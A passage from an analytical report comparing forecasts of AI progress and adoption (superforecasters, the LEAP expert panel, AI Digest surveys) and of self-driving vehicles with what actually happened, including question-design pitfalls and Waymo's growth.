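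Discussion brought the superforecasters closer to one another. One question asked when a single AI system would pass a two-hour conversation test with judges trying to expose it as an AI, answer questions in many fields, solve programming problems like those in job interviews, and quickly learn a difficult video game. Over the tournament, the spread of the superforecasters' median dates shrank by 38 percent, while the AI experts' spread grew by 35 percent. Only nine AI experts answered, so one person changing their mind could account for much of that growth. Each group's final median forecast was 2060 for the superforecasters and 2046 for the AI experts.

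The superforecasters gave much lower probabilities when a question required AI to do more than pass tests. In a survey after the tournament, they gave a 13 percent chance that by 2070 cheap AI systems would be able to replace human labor completely, or would transform the economy just as deeply. They gave a 3.8 percent chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15 percent in at least one year by 2070. Such growth would require people to use AI on a huge scale, so the superforecasters' 2060 date is not a forecast of when AI will transform the economy.

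These small probabilities were not very consistent. The same superforecasters gave a 3 percent chance of such growth by 2100, although the chance by 2100 should be at least as high as the chance by 2070. The experts as a whole gave 16 percent by 2070 and 10 percent by 2100. Hadshar notes that this survey, unlike the tournament, offered no reward for accuracy and involved no teamwork.

The people who forecast best over three years did not agree about the risks by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between short-run accuracy and beliefs about each of the long-run risks, and none was statistically significant. Agreement among the best forecasters would have been a reason to take their view more seriously.

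There could still be a real link, because 38 questions measure a person's skill only roughly. If luck caused three quarters of the variation in short-run scores, a true correlation of 0.4 would appear as only about 0.2. For now, the superforecasters' good record on short-range questions is little reason to accept their lower estimates of long-run risk, and the experts' better forecasts on four AI questions don't show that their greater concern is justified.

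## Recent panels on AI progress and its use at work

The 2022 tournament could not show whether forecasters underestimate what AI can do and overestimate how quickly people adopt it. Since June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has asked the same people to forecast both AI capabilities and adoption in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP).

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the 339 experts on the panel at its launch. The launch announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, lists 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public also take part. The institute sends out new questions roughly once a month and plans to continue through 2028.

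For most quantities, panelists give a median, a low figure they think the outcome has a 25 percent chance of falling below, and a high figure they think it has a 25 percent chance of exceeding. They also explain their reasoning in writing. About half of the total variation in the experts' forecasts comes from disagreement between experts, and the rest comes from each expert's own uncertainty.

In LEAP, computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists gave significantly different forecasts in only 32 of 408 comparisons, not many more than chance would produce. Tichy, by contrast, had found that specialists who worked in business were the most optimistic. LEAP's superforecasters mostly agreed with the experts but expected slightly less progress.

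The tenth wave closed on July 7, 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* explains that many of the wave's questions concern distant outcomes, such as American life expectancy in 2100. The institute has compared a few individual forecasts with what happened but does not appear to have published an accuracy score for the whole panel.

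### Capability forecasts that events overtook

In November and December 2025, panelists forecast the best AI score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent on the benchmark's problems for the third quarter of 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

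The experts' forecast was too low, but the 33 percent figure is less precise than it seems. A reader of the institute's report pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so each is worth almost seven percentage points. GPT-5.2 had solved five, and the experts' 14 percent for 2026 amounted to about two.

The question also uses the highest score on any quarter's problems, so luck can raise the result. A model that solves a fifth of such problems on average has a 16 percent chance of solving at least five in a set of 15. Over four sets, its chance of doing so at least once is about 51 percent. Forecasters who considered only a typical score would have guessed too low even if they had judged the technology correctly. That could explain some of the error, but it can hardly explain why a result forecast for 2030 arrived within weeks.

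Panelists came closer on a measure from METR, a group that tests AI systems. METR's *80 percent time horizon* is the length of software task that an AI model completes successfully 80 percent of the time, where length means how long the task takes a human expert. The best figure was 1.5 hours when the eighth wave opened on April 20, 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives these median forecasts:

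| Group | Longest time horizon by end of 2026 | Year when it reaches 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR published a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That exceeded the public's forecast for the end of the year and was 18 minutes short of the experts'. The final answer cannot be lower than this result, because the question asks for the longest horizon achieved. The experts' median would be too high only if progress almost stopped for the rest of the year.

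The experts' forecasts for the two dates are also hard to reconcile. The time horizon has to double about every seven months to grow from 1.5 hours in April to 3.4 hours in December, but only about every three years after that to reach 8 hours by the end of 2030. The superforecasters' dates imply a milder slowdown, to a doubling every 20 months. A sharp slowdown is possible, but it would be odd for one to start just as the year ends. The panelists probably extended the recent trend for the near date and relied on a general feeling about hard problems for the distant one.

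They have since come to expect somewhat more impact from AI. In the first and eighth waves, the institute asked how AI's impact by 2040 would rank among past technologies, on a scale where credit cards are a 7, electricity an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, and the public's only from 7.18 to 7.25.

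### How many hours, and how much money

LEAP's clearest question about use is what share of American work hours people will spend using generative AI, which produces text, images or code. In the third wave, the median expert forecast 18 percent for 2030 and the median member of the public 10 percent. Few of the older surveys included a question like this, about wide deployment at a stated scale.

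The institute wrongly told the panelists that the current share was 2 percent, based on an early version of a study of workers' own reports. A later version put the share between 1.6 and 6.6 percent in November 2024, and Murphy and colleagues now use the midpoint, 4.1 percent. An expert who answered 18 percent thought this was nine times the current level, but it was closer to four times.

The error makes the forecast hard to interpret. With the right baseline, someone who arrived at 18 percent by picturing how offices would work in 2030 might have given the same answer, but someone who multiplied the current figure by nine would have answered 37 percent.

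The study's range is also wide, with a top estimate about four times the bottom one. If a 2030 study had the same proportions and a midpoint of 18 percent, its range would be 7 to 29 percent. The institute will judge the forecasts against a later edition of the study, or a similar one that a group of experts selects. Growth at a constant percentage rate from 4.1 percent in late 2024 to 18 percent at the end of 2030 would put the share at about 7 percent at the end of 2026 and just under 9 percent a year later. Figures well above these would suggest that the experts underestimated how fast use would spread.

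In *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, Highfill and Samuels compared businesses' forecasts of their own AI use with their actual use, based on a US Census Bureau survey for 2023 to 2026. Adoption was at first slower than the businesses expected, then briefly faster, and more recently close to what they expected. Businesses know their own plans and obstacles better than any panel does, but even they were too optimistic at the start. A firm that uses AI for one task counts as a user, so these figures reveal little about how many working hours involve AI.

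A survey by AI Digest, an online publication, provides a more dramatic case of underestimated growth. It collected forecasts for the end of 2025 from 421 people, mostly readers of its newsletter and followers on social media. Nearly three quarters reported some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, so they were far more bullish than the academic researchers in Grace's surveys, whose combined date was 2047. Epoch AI lists the results:

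| Measure | At time of forecast | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
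| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The benchmark forecasts were roughly right, except on Cybench, a test of hacking skill. Some respondents had expected AI companies to avoid publishing high Cybench scores because such scores would attract scrutiny, so their forecasts reflected what companies would report as well as what the models could do.

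The nearly perfect forecast for FrontierMath was partly luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had raised the best score from 2 to about 24 percent. The median forecast was too low before the announcement and somewhat too high after it, and the combined figure fell between the two.

The revenue forecast was the worst of the underestimates. Actual *annualized* revenue (the current rate of sales projected over a full year) was $30.4 billion, almost double the median forecast. Part of the gap came from another outdated baseline, because the survey's $4.7 billion used OpenAI's figure for August 2024. By the end of that year, OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the survey's baseline, and multiplying the updated baseline by the same factor gives about $22 billion, still well short of the actual figure.

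The respondents were also overconfident about revenue. The ranges they gave an 80 percent chance of containing the answer contained it only 58 percent of the time, compared with 86 or 87 percent on three of the five benchmarks.

This is good evidence against the view that panels always expect use too soon. Customers pay for AI because they use it or intend to, and they were paying far more than a group of enthusiasts had predicted a year earlier. Forecasters in the earlier Metaculus tournament did overestimate economic indicators, but so slightly that chance could explain it, according to *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*.

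Revenue is an imperfect measure of how widely people use AI, however, because a small number of heavy users can supply much of it. Revenue could double while the typical office worker uses AI no more than before, and detecting that would require the work-hours question or a similar one. A similar problem arose in LEAP's tenth wave, when panelists forecast that American chatbot users would on average want about $450 to give up AI for a month in 2026. Some panelists noted that a minority of heavy users would dominate such an average.

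The forecast for public attention, by contrast, was too high. About six in 1,000 people polled named technology as the country's biggest problem, while the forecasters expected 20. Some forecasters had predicted that job losses and safety worries would alarm the public. Others seem to have just picked a small round number.

The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* suggests a bolder conclusion, that the world would "naively" seem to be on track for machines that outdo people in 2030, because respondents were about right on benchmarks and 2030 was their median date for such machines. But people can agree on next year's benchmark scores and still disagree by decades about what those scores lead to. Respondents who expected such machines after 2030 did slightly better on the benchmarks than those who expected them sooner, though the difference was well within chance.

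Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* that experts who study the economy disagreed mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how fast AI would progress. A good record of forecasting benchmark results is therefore weak evidence that someone can forecast AI's effects.

### When an event counts as having happened

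Some LEAP questions have rules that put the official date years after the event most readers have in mind. The question about the Millennium Prize problems is the clearest example. Panelists gave the probability that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, one of the problems by the end of 2027, 2030 and 2040. The median expert gave 20.4 percent for 2030 and 60 percent for 2040. A quarter of the experts gave more than 81 percent for 2040, and another quarter gave less than 30 percent.

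The Riemann hypothesis was one of six problems still open when the panel answered in 2025, and its AI-assisted proof came in November 2026. But the question depends on whether the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, reports that it accepts a solution. Its rules require publication in a suitable outlet, a wait of at least two years after that, and general acceptance by mathematicians. If people found the proof with AI's help, a majority of five specialists must then agree that the AI's part was original and important, and that the proof would probably have been impossible without it.

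The proof therefore cannot count by the end of 2027. To count by the end of 2030, it has to be published by the end of 2028, and the Clay Institute has to act promptly after the two-year wait. The only precedent is the Poincaré conjecture, the one problem solved before the panel began. In that case, seven years passed between publication and the institute's announcement that the conditions for the prize had been met.

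Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, found the two-year rule while preparing his forecast. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, he explains that he gave only 2 percent for 2027 because of this rule. He gave 40 percent for 2030 and 80 percent for 2040. When the 2027 question resolves as "no", his Brier score penalty will be 0.0004, while someone who gave 90 percent because they correctly foresaw a proof by then will get 0.81.

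Mayland deserves credit for answering the question the institute asked. But his low 2027 figure was not a forecast that AI would be unable to do the mathematics, and his score will not show who understood AI better. He suspected that the same rule had lowered other panelists' forecasts for 2030, though some may not have known about it. The median of 20 percent may therefore combine forecasts about a proof with forecasts about a prize committee's decision.

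LEAP's question about *artificial general intelligence* (AGI) includes delays of another kind. In every mainly non-physical occupation, the system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks. It must be commercially available and cost no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labor. More than half of LEAP's panelists must also agree that such a system exists.

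In this report's terms, the question is about availability, whereas Grace's surveys are about feasibility. If a laboratory had a system that met the performance standard but kept it for its own research, the event would not count as having happened. METR's time-horizon question does not require availability, so METR could count the Mythos preview in May even though Anthropic was voluntarily withholding the model.

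In the institute's survey, the median expert gave an 80 percent chance that AGI would arrive before 2100. The median forecast of 2050 assumes that it does, so the two answers together give a 40 percent chance by 2050. The institute's headline, that most experts expect AGI before 2100 "with a median forecast that it will occur ...", could be misread as an even chance by that date.

The overall chance reaches 50 percent when the conditional chance reaches 62.5 percent, because 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. The experts' conditional medians were 50 percent by 2050 and 75 percent by 2065, so a straight line between them puts the even-chance date at about 2057. This is approximate, since it multiplies the medians of two separate answers. Still, the headline date is probably several years too early for anyone who wants an unconditional forecast. (A footnote to the same report defines AGI as beating the top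 human performance, a higher standard than the 90th percentile.)

A timing rule also decided a question on government restrictions. In the ninth wave, experts gave an even chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On June 12, 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) explains that the suspension did not count because Anthropic had already released the models. A planner worried about losing access to a model would probably have counted it.

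Companies can also change the outcome when they do the measuring. AI Digest asked respondents whether OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings for its models in four areas. OpenAI raised three of the ratings. The median respondent had put the chances of those increases at 65, 60 and 30 percent. The fourth question, about persuasion, could not be resolved because OpenAI removed that category from its framework.

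### Votes that became probabilities

One of LEAP's best-known results was initially based on a misreading of the survey question. The institute described three scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. In the "slow" scenario AI is a capable assistant, in the "moderate" one it is an effective collaborator, and in the "rapid" one it rivals or surpasses the best people in most fields. Murphy and colleagues originally reported that the average expert gave rapid progress a 23 percent chance and slow progress a 28 percent chance.

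But the institute had asked the experts what percentage of LEAP panelists would, in December 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. Their answers were not those probabilities. Yarrow Bouchard's *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) compares this to an election forecast, where predicting that a candidate will get 55 percent of the vote does not mean that the candidate has a 55 percent chance of winning.

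The difference can be large. Suppose an expert thinks that 90 percent of the panel will choose "rapid" if progress really is rapid, and 20 percent will choose it if not. If the expert puts the chance of rapid progress at 23 percent, the expected share of votes is

0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 36%

An expert with the same view of the panel who answers 23 percent must believe that rapid progress has only about a 4 percent chance. An expert with other assumptions about the panel could give the same answer but believe the chance is quite different.

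In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, titotal points out that the best answer also depends on the scoring rule. LEAP penalizes squared error, so the best answer is the average of the possible vote shares, which is 36 percent in this example. If it penalized absolute error, the best answer would be the median, 20 percent. Few people would work this out while filling in a long survey whose description of the scenarios ran to several pages.

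The institute accepted the criticism and corrected both the paper and the launch announcement by early December 2025. Both now state that the average expert expects 23 percent of panelists to say that the world most closely resembles the rapid scenario. The new wording matches the question, but at least one superforecaster said he had misread the question, and titotal suspects that many others did too, so nobody can tell how many of the answers were really probabilities.

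The institute's researchers chose the unusual wording so that they could reward accurate forecasts. People may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, but anyone can count votes. Ezra Karger, one of the researchers, also argued that asking about the panel's view keeps one stubborn member's opinion from distorting the result. He added that each of the paper's main findings rested on several pieces of evidence, and titotal agreed that the error did not invalidate the rest of the paper. But titotal would have first asked each expert for their own probability, and then for a forecast of the vote, so that the institute could score the forecast.

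Bouchard also objected that even the slow scenario assumed a lot of progress, such as household robots that can load a dishwasher in some modern homes. With no option for less progress, panelists might have taken this scenario as a minimum and raised their other answers. One of the LEAP researchers replied that the question asked only for the closest match, and that some people thought AI had already reached the slow scenario.

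Similar disagreement could affect the AGI question, which also depends on a vote. That question avoids the earlier mistake by asking for the probability that more than half of the panel will agree. But panelists in 2025 could not agree on whether AI had already reached the lowest of three levels, so some may not accept that AGI has arrived until years after a system meets the written definition. The forecast of 2050 includes the time panelists expect it to take to convince one another.

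## Self-driving vehicles

Anyone can check forecasts about self-driving vehicles against ride counts and vehicle registrations, without relying on opinions about whether the technology has arrived. Some of the most detailed early forecasts date from 2014, when Steven Underwood of the University of Michigan-Dearborn ran a three-round Delphi survey of 20 experts in robotics, vehicles and transportation. He then put the same questions to people at two conferences, the Automated Vehicles Symposium in San Francisco and a meeting of the Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE) in Detroit.

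The questions used SAE's levels of automation. At Level 2 the car steers and brakes, but the driver must watch the road. At Level 3 the car monitors the road, and the driver must take over when alerted. A Level 4 car can bring itself to a safe stop if nobody responds, though it may work only in certain places or conditions. A Level 5 car can drive wherever a person could.

Each question asked for the year of market introduction, which means availability. Underwood, in *Automated, Connected, and Electric Vehicle Systems*, gives these results:

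| System | Expert panel's median | Symposium's median | Middle half of symposium answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow shuttle in pedestrian zones | 2016 | 2018 | 2016–2020 |
| Freeway driving, driver takes over if alerted (Level 3) | 2018 | 2019 | 2018–2020 |
| Freeway driving, car makes itself safe (Level 4) | 2019 | 2020 | 2018–2024 |
| Trucks in close convoy, a driver in each (Level 4) | 2020 | 2020 | 2019–2024 |
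| Freeways and streets, a person in the driver's seat (Level 4) | 2025 | 2025 | 2024–2030 |
| Full automation, no driver (Level 5) | 2030 | 2030 | 2027–2035 |

The panel and the symposium's attendees agree closely, but Underwood showed the attendees the panel's medians before they answered, so the agreement adds little evidence. His report gives both 217 and 228 as the number who replied, out of about 560 attendees. Underwood (2015), in *Future of Automated Vehicles*, gives the number of replies as 250.

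Company promises may also have influenced the panel's dates. Underwood's report charts the plans carmakers had announced by then, and several carmakers promised automated highway driving in 2018 or 2020, similar to the panel's forecasts. Most of his respondents came from the automotive industry, so they had reason to believe those plans and perhaps to repeat them.

The forecast dates for self-driving on freeways were too early for cars that people can buy. *Where to next?*, a report by the consulting firm McKinsey on a survey of industry leaders, dates the first Level 3 releases only to "recent years". Its respondents expected the first commercial use of Level 4 to be robotaxis rather than private cars, so the Level 4 freeway car forecast for 2020 had evidently still not reached the market.

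Robotaxis did much better than the panel expected. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and gave 15 million rides in 2025 (Hong, 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*). Underwood's report used a robotic taxi as its example of full automation, and by that standard the panel's forecast of 2030 came true ten years early. But Level 5 also means driving anywhere a person could, and Waymo's cars stay within set areas, so on a strict reading the forecast has not come true.

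The panel was therefore wrong about the order as well as the dates. It expected private cars that drive themselves on freeways to come first and driverless taxis last. Taxis probably came first because an operator can choose which streets they serve, while people who buy a car want to take it anywhere. An operator can also have staff help the cars remotely and spread the cost of the equipment over many rides a day.

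Publicity soon made it unclear which stage the dates referred to. In the headline of *The road ahead*, the University of Michigan-Dearborn said that automated freeway driving would "become common in the next decade", although the medians were for market introduction. WardsAuto quoted Underwood telling the Detroit conference that "2020 is the date for introduction of all these systems". That date fits freeway driving and truck convoys, but his respondents expected cars that could handle city streets in 2025 or 2030.

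The public expected much faster change. *When will most cars be able to drive fully automatically?* covers 15 online surveys between 2014 and 2019, which asked 18,970 people in 128 countries when most cars in their own country would be able to do so. The median answer was 2030, the year the symposium's attendees expected the first fully automated vehicle to go on sale. Another version of the study, *When will most cars drive fully automatically?*, reports a median of 2040 among respondents from a technical university.

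Executives were later more cautious than those at the symposium had been. Greentech Media's *Not So Fast. Fully Autonomous Vehicles Are More Than a Decade Away* describes an informal poll of 300 executives in the late 2010s. Nearly three quarters said that American consumers would not be able to buy a Level 5 car before 2030.

### Industry leaders push back their dates

McKinsey's survey was its third, and it compares some of the answers with those from 2023:

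| Use | 2023 survey | Latest survey | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxis at large scale worldwide | 2029 | 2030 | 1 year later |
| Level 4 "urban pilots" for private cars | 2030 | 2032 | 2 years later |
| Viable fully autonomous trucks | 2031 | 2032 | 1 year later |

("Pilot" here probably means a system that drives the car in cities, as in "autopilot", and not a trial.)

If two years passed between the surveys, as McKinsey's schedule suggests, the expected wait for robotaxis and trucks still fell by a year, while the wait for private cars did not change because their forecast date slipped by two years. The rows also describe different stages. "Large scale" means wide deployment, although McKinsey doesn't give a number, while a truck could be viable before any freight company used it.

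The company leaders in McKinsey's survey have moved their dates for self-driving later. In 2023, 52 percent of respondents expected the mass market for private cars to move to Level 3 or higher. Now 39 percent do, and 49 percent expect it to center on advanced Level 2 systems in 2035. Leaders of companies that depend on investors have a reason to name early dates, which makes the delay more believable than the dates. But some may benefit from later dates, since a company that sells driver assistance gains if customers think self-driving is far off. McKinsey also has an interest, because it advises companies in this market.

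The respondents ranked high costs as the biggest obstacle, ahead of liability and regulation. They thought the software for a city robotaxi, or for a truck that can drive a whole journey, would need more than $3 billion of investment. Their cost estimates for autonomous trucks had risen by 50 to 60 percent since 2023. Underwood's panel had ranked technology as the hardest barrier to full automation, while at the symposium liability had ranked first and technology fourth. The industry leaders' answers suggest that companies now worry more about paying for the vehicles than about whether they will work.

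### Trucks

In the 2016 survey, AI researchers expected that machines would be able to drive trucks better and more cheaply than people by 2027. A table at the end of *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* appears to put this 31 to 46 years away, but its row labels are almost certainly mixed up. The row labeled "retail salesperson" gives medians of 10 to 13 years for researchers educated in Asia, North America and Europe, which fits the published date for trucks.

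Driverless freight is still at an early stage. McKinsey reports the first driverless demonstrations. Goldman Sachs counted "just a handful" of autonomous trucks in commercial fleets when it forecast about 25,000 for 2030. At the time of that count, about 1,500 robotaxis were operating in the United States. Waymo alone had more than twice that many in September 2026, so more trucks may be running by now.

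The researchers forecast when self-driving trucks would be feasible, so a low number of trucks on the road doesn't refute them. The demonstrations don't confirm the forecast either, because a truck that drives itself between two depots beside a freeway avoids the city streets at each end, and drivers also inspect the vehicle and secure the load. The best available check is the industry leaders' estimate of 2032 for viable trucks. If "viable" means roughly "better and cheaper than a driver", these leaders think the researchers' date of 2027 is about five years too early.

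### The share of American ride-hailing trips

In the first wave of LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panelists to forecast the share of American ride-hailing trips that self-driving vehicles at Level 4 or above would provide in 2027 and 2030. It gave them a baseline of 0.27 percent for the last quarter of 2024, based on Waymo alone. The experts' median forecast for 2027 was 7.3 percent. Mayland, a superforecaster, forecast 2.2 percent for 2027 and 17.3 percent for 2030.

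The growth each forecast needs follows from the baseline. If the share multiplies by g every year for three years, then

0.27 × g³ = 7.3, so g = ∛27.0 ≈ 3.0

0.27 × g³ = 2.2, so g = ∛8.1 ≈ 2.0

The share would have to triple every year to meet the experts' forecast and double every year to meet Mayland's. His forecast for 2030 continues at the same pace, since 2.2 × 2³ is 17.6.

| End of year | Share if it triples | Share if it doubles |
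|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 0.27% | 0.27% |
| 2025 | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| 2026 | 2.4% | 1.1% |
| 2027 | 7.3% | 2.2% |

These figures slightly understate the growth that both forecasts require, because the question concerns 2027 as a whole. The share would have to grow about 3.5-fold annually to average 7.3 percent over that year, or about 2.2-fold annually to average 2.2 percent.

Mayland told the Forecasting Research Institute that he started from Waymo's figures and a Goldman Sachs analysis, which suggested a doubling each year. He thought he could be wrong if light regulation sped up growth, especially if Tesla managed to turn cars already on the road into robotaxis, or if an accident caused a backlash. He thought the other panelists had given too little weight to factories, capital and local rules, and compared AI to a battery that charges quickly but discharges slowly.

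Waymo's first year fitted the experts' path, as its rides more than tripled between 2024 and 2025. Growth has since slowed in California, its largest market. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports state data showing a record 1.53 million rides there in September 2026, only 50 percent more than a year earlier.

Waymo has been adding cities elsewhere, so its national growth must be faster than that. *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) reproduces a Bloomberg table of Waymo's fleets in September 2026, totaling about 3,800 vehicles, at least 2,100 of them in the San Francisco and Los Angeles areas. If the other cars were as busy as those, Waymo was giving about 650,000 rides a week nationwide, compared with an average of about 290,000 in 2025. That is close to doubling every year. Cars in new cities are probably less busy, so the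 true figure may be lower.

Herger's own estimate of 4 million rides a month, or more than 900,000 a week, is almost certainly too high. It includes 1.4 million monthly rides in the San Francisco Bay Area alone, but the state counted only about 1.28 million a month in all of California in July and August.

Goldman Sachs analysts expected about 35,000 robotaxis to capture roughly 8 percent of the US rideshare market in 2030. At that ratio, 3,800 vehicles would have about 0.9 percent, or somewhat more if today's market is smaller than 2030's. This second estimate is close to the 1.1 percent on the doubling path and far below 2.4 percent. Other companies' driverless trips also count, but they would have to outnumber Waymo's to bring the share to 2.4 percent.

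Mayland's forecast for 2027 therefore looks about right, and the experts' looks much too high. At Goldman's ratio, the experts' 7.3 percent would require about 32,000 vehicles, more than eight times Waymo's present fleet. The experts may have extrapolated from the growth in Waymo's rides, which were tripling when they answered in 2025. By contrast, forecasters greatly underestimated how fast AI companies' revenue would grow. Unlike a robotaxi company, a chatbot company can add customers without a permit for each city or a car for every two dozen daily rides.

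Mayland's forecast for 2030 could still be too optimistic. His figure of 17.3 percent is more than twice Goldman's for that year, and rides in California grew by 50 percent, which suggests that they stop doubling once a city has had the service for a few years.

### From a car that can drive to a service people use

The World Economic Forum (2025) considers robotaxis technologically proven and attributes their slow rollout to the high costs of software, infrastructure and scaling. It expects large numbers of them in only 40 to 80 cities worldwide by 2035. Once a company has a working car, several steps remain before it can offer a service, and a delay in any of them delays the service.

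A company first has to show that its cars are safe, which takes a long time because deadly crashes are rare. Suppose that human drivers are involved in one death per 100 million miles, which is close to the American rate. If robotaxis were exactly as dangerous, the chance of driving m hundred million miles without a death would be e^(−m), which falls to 5 percent when m is 3. A company would therefore need about 300 million miles without a death to be 95 percent confident that its cars were safer than people, and a single death would raise the requirement to about 470 million. Waymo passed 300 million autonomous miles only in October 2026, according to *Waymo supera 300 milhões de milhas autônomas, mas prejuízo dispara* (Fraga 2026). Some of those miles tested older software.

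Minor crashes provide evidence sooner than serious ones. Waymo reported 201 collisions in California in the third quarter of 2026, or 6.0 per million miles, the lowest rate in the seven quarters of comparable state data. This rate is hard to compare with human drivers' because California counts any contact, however slight, and few people report a scraped bumper.

In mid-August 2026, California's regulators approved an expansion of Waymo's service to cover 18 counties. The area on which the company reports to the state grew from 1,796 census tracts to 6,298, a count that includes everywhere Waymo may go, whether or not it takes passengers there. Waymo opened in San Diego on September 1 with a few dozen cars and a zone of 50 square miles, compared with more than 1,200 cars and 330 square miles in the San Francisco area.

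Waymo starts small in most new cities. Denver and Tampa began with dozens of cars, and Houston had little more than 50. In February 2026, Waymo operated in six metropolitan areas and announced plans to enter more than 20 additional cities during the year. By late October it was in 15. Although this was a company's plan rather than an expert panel's forecast, it shows that even the people deploying a technology can easily overestimate how fast it will spread.

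Growth also takes cars and money. To reach Goldman's figure of 35,000 robotaxis by the end of 2030, operators would together have to add about 600 a month from September 2026. An ordinary car factory can build that many vehicles in a day or two, so paying for them and keeping them busy is probably harder than building them. Hong reports that the Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026. The division's other businesses account for some of that loss, so Waymo's own result is unclear. Waymo raised $16 billion from investors in February and borrowed another $5 billion in October.

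California data show that Waymo spends some of its money on driving empty cars and providing remote help. Its cars drove 47.9 percent of their miles without a passenger in the third quarter, up from 41.1 percent in the previous quarter. Remote staff had to help stopped cars 161,824 times, or about four times per 100 rides. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, or that cars were preparing for new areas; in either case, adding cars doesn't add passengers at the same rate.

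A company's service can also shrink after it has expanded. Waymo stopped using freeways for more than two months in 2026 and resumed at the end of July. Its California rides in July and August averaged about 9 percent below June's level, then rose 24 percent in September as freeway access returned.

In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a car operated by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The Cruise car hit her too, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month, and the company halted its driverless service everywhere. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

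Such interruptions greatly affect a forecast that assumes steady doubling. If the share of trips stayed flat for one year and doubled in every other, Mayland's forecast of 17.3 percent for 2030 would fall to about 8.7 percent, almost the same as Goldman's.

### How long new features take to reach most cars

A small number of robotaxis can take a noticeable share of trips, since Waymo's California cars provided up to 24 rides a day each in September. Self-driving cars that people own would spread more slowly, because owners keep their cars for a long time. The average American passenger vehicle is 12.8 years old, according to the National Safety Council.

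The record of simpler features gives an idea of the delay. Highway Loss Data Institute's *Predicted availability of safety features on registered vehicles* (2024), from an insurance research group, combines vehicle registrations with data on which models have each feature:

| Feature | First model year | Standard on new models, 2023 | On registered vehicles, 2023 | On 95% of registered vehicles |
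|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic emergency braking | 2006 | 78% | 28% | 2045 |
| The same, with pedestrian detection | 2011 | 77% | 21% | 2046 |
| Adaptive cruise control with lane centering | 2014 | 23% | 5% | after 2050 |

Two successive delays slow the spread of a new car feature. Carmakers usually offer it first on a few expensive models, and nine years after its introduction automatic braking was standard on only 6 percent of model lines. Once most new cars have the feature, the older cars without it still have to wear out. If owners replaced a twentieth of all vehicles each year, even a feature fitted to every new car from the first day would take ten years to reach half of them. The institute expects automatic braking to reach half of all vehicles in 2028, 22 years after its introduction.

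Regulation speeds up the adoption of a safety feature in new vehicles, but not the replacement of older vehicles. Electronic stability control, which helps prevent skids, appeared in 1995, and the US government has required it on new light vehicles since September 2011. The institute does not expect it to be available on 95 percent of registered vehicles until 2034.

Lane-centering cruise control, which steers and controls speed on a freeway while the driver keeps watch, is a good comparison for the 2014 forecasts because it arrived that same year. Nine years later, about one registered vehicle in 20 had it, and the institute projected in its 2025 update that the share would be 24 percent in 2029. If this much simpler feature was still rare after nine years, automated freeway driving had little chance of becoming common within a decade.

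Forecasts of how quickly an existing feature will spread through the vehicle fleet have been fairly accurate. In December 2020, the Highway Loss Data Institute (2020) expected the share of vehicles with automatic braking to rise from 8 percent in 2019 to between 25 and 30 percent in 2024. It later estimated 28 percent for 2023, which implies about 33 percent for 2024, so the forecast was slightly low. The institute had an easier task than an expert panel, because the feature had already been invented and most of the cars on the road in 2024 were already in use in 2020.

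A software update could avoid the wait if cars already on the road had the necessary sensors and computers, a possibility Mayland considered for Tesla. At the end of 2025, though, Tesla's small robotaxi service in Austin still relied on safety monitors, according to S&P Global Mobility (2025).

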